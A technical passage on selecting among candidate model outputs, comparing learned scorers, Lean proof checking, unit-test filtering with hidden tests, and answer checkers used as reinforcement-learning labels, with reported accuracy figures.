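Better training data requires someone or something to judge which candidate is better. For research proposals, even experts may disagree. Suppose a model matches experts' choices between pairs of proposals 60% of the time, compared with 77% for another expert and 50% for guessing. With 100 test pairs, the standard error would be about 5 percentage points, so the model would be only two standard errors above guessing.

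The difference between 60% and 77% matters more in larger pools. Suppose a pool of ten proposals contains one that is better than the rest, and scores are normally distributed with equal spreads. A scorer that picks the better proposal in 60% of pairwise comparisons would select the best of the ten about 17% of the time, compared with 36% for a scorer that is right in 77% of comparisons and 10% for a random choice. Training a model on the experts' choices could narrow this gap, but it would also teach the model any mistakes the experts share.

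### Replacing the reward model with an outside check

For formal proofs, a proof assistant such as Lean can replace the reward model, because it accepts a proof only if every step follows from its rules. The selector can return the first proof that Lean accepts, so accuracy equals coverage and adding candidates never lowers it. Sunkaraneni and colleagues tested a learned selector without access to Lean's results on 164 hard problems from miniF2F, a set of formal mathematics problems. The selector raised accuracy from 19.5% to 25.0%, while checking the same five proofs per problem with Lean would have given 32.3%. Even with Lean, someone still has to confirm that the formal statement means the same as the original question.

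Unit tests are less complete, because a program can pass them all and still be wrong. Sunkaraneni and colleagues drew five programs per problem on LiveCodeBench. Filtering these with the public tests raised accuracy from 70.2% to 75.2%, the same gain as the learned selector. An oracle that picked a correct program whenever there was one would have reached 81.0%. So on nearly 6% of problems, the filter returned a program that passed the public tests but failed the hidden ones, even though the pool contained a correct one.

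Incomplete tests therefore bring back the problem of overrated wrong solutions. Like the accept-or-reject checker described earlier, they limit accuracy to the share of accepted programs that are correct, however many programs are written. More tests help only if they catch mistakes that the existing ones miss. If the generator writes the tests, they may miss the same cases as its programs.

Programs that compare a final answer with a known one can also make mistakes, which matters when they supply training labels. Aggarwal and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a 4-billion-parameter model on problems whose answers were equations, matrices and similar objects. The model's average accuracy was 13.3% before training. It fell to 9.5% after training with a checker that agreed with humans on 83% of a set of deliberately difficult cases, but rose to 31.8% with a checker that agreed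 on 95%. On a dataset with mostly numerical answers, the choice of checker made a difference of less than 2 points.

When the tests are useful but incomplete, the selector can discard every program that fails them and then rank the rest with a learned scorer, as Anthropic did on SWE-bench Verified. Keeping some tests hidden from the selector gives an estimate of what share of accepted programs are still wrong. If that share rises with N, programs accepted from a larger pool are more likely to have passed because of gaps in the tests.
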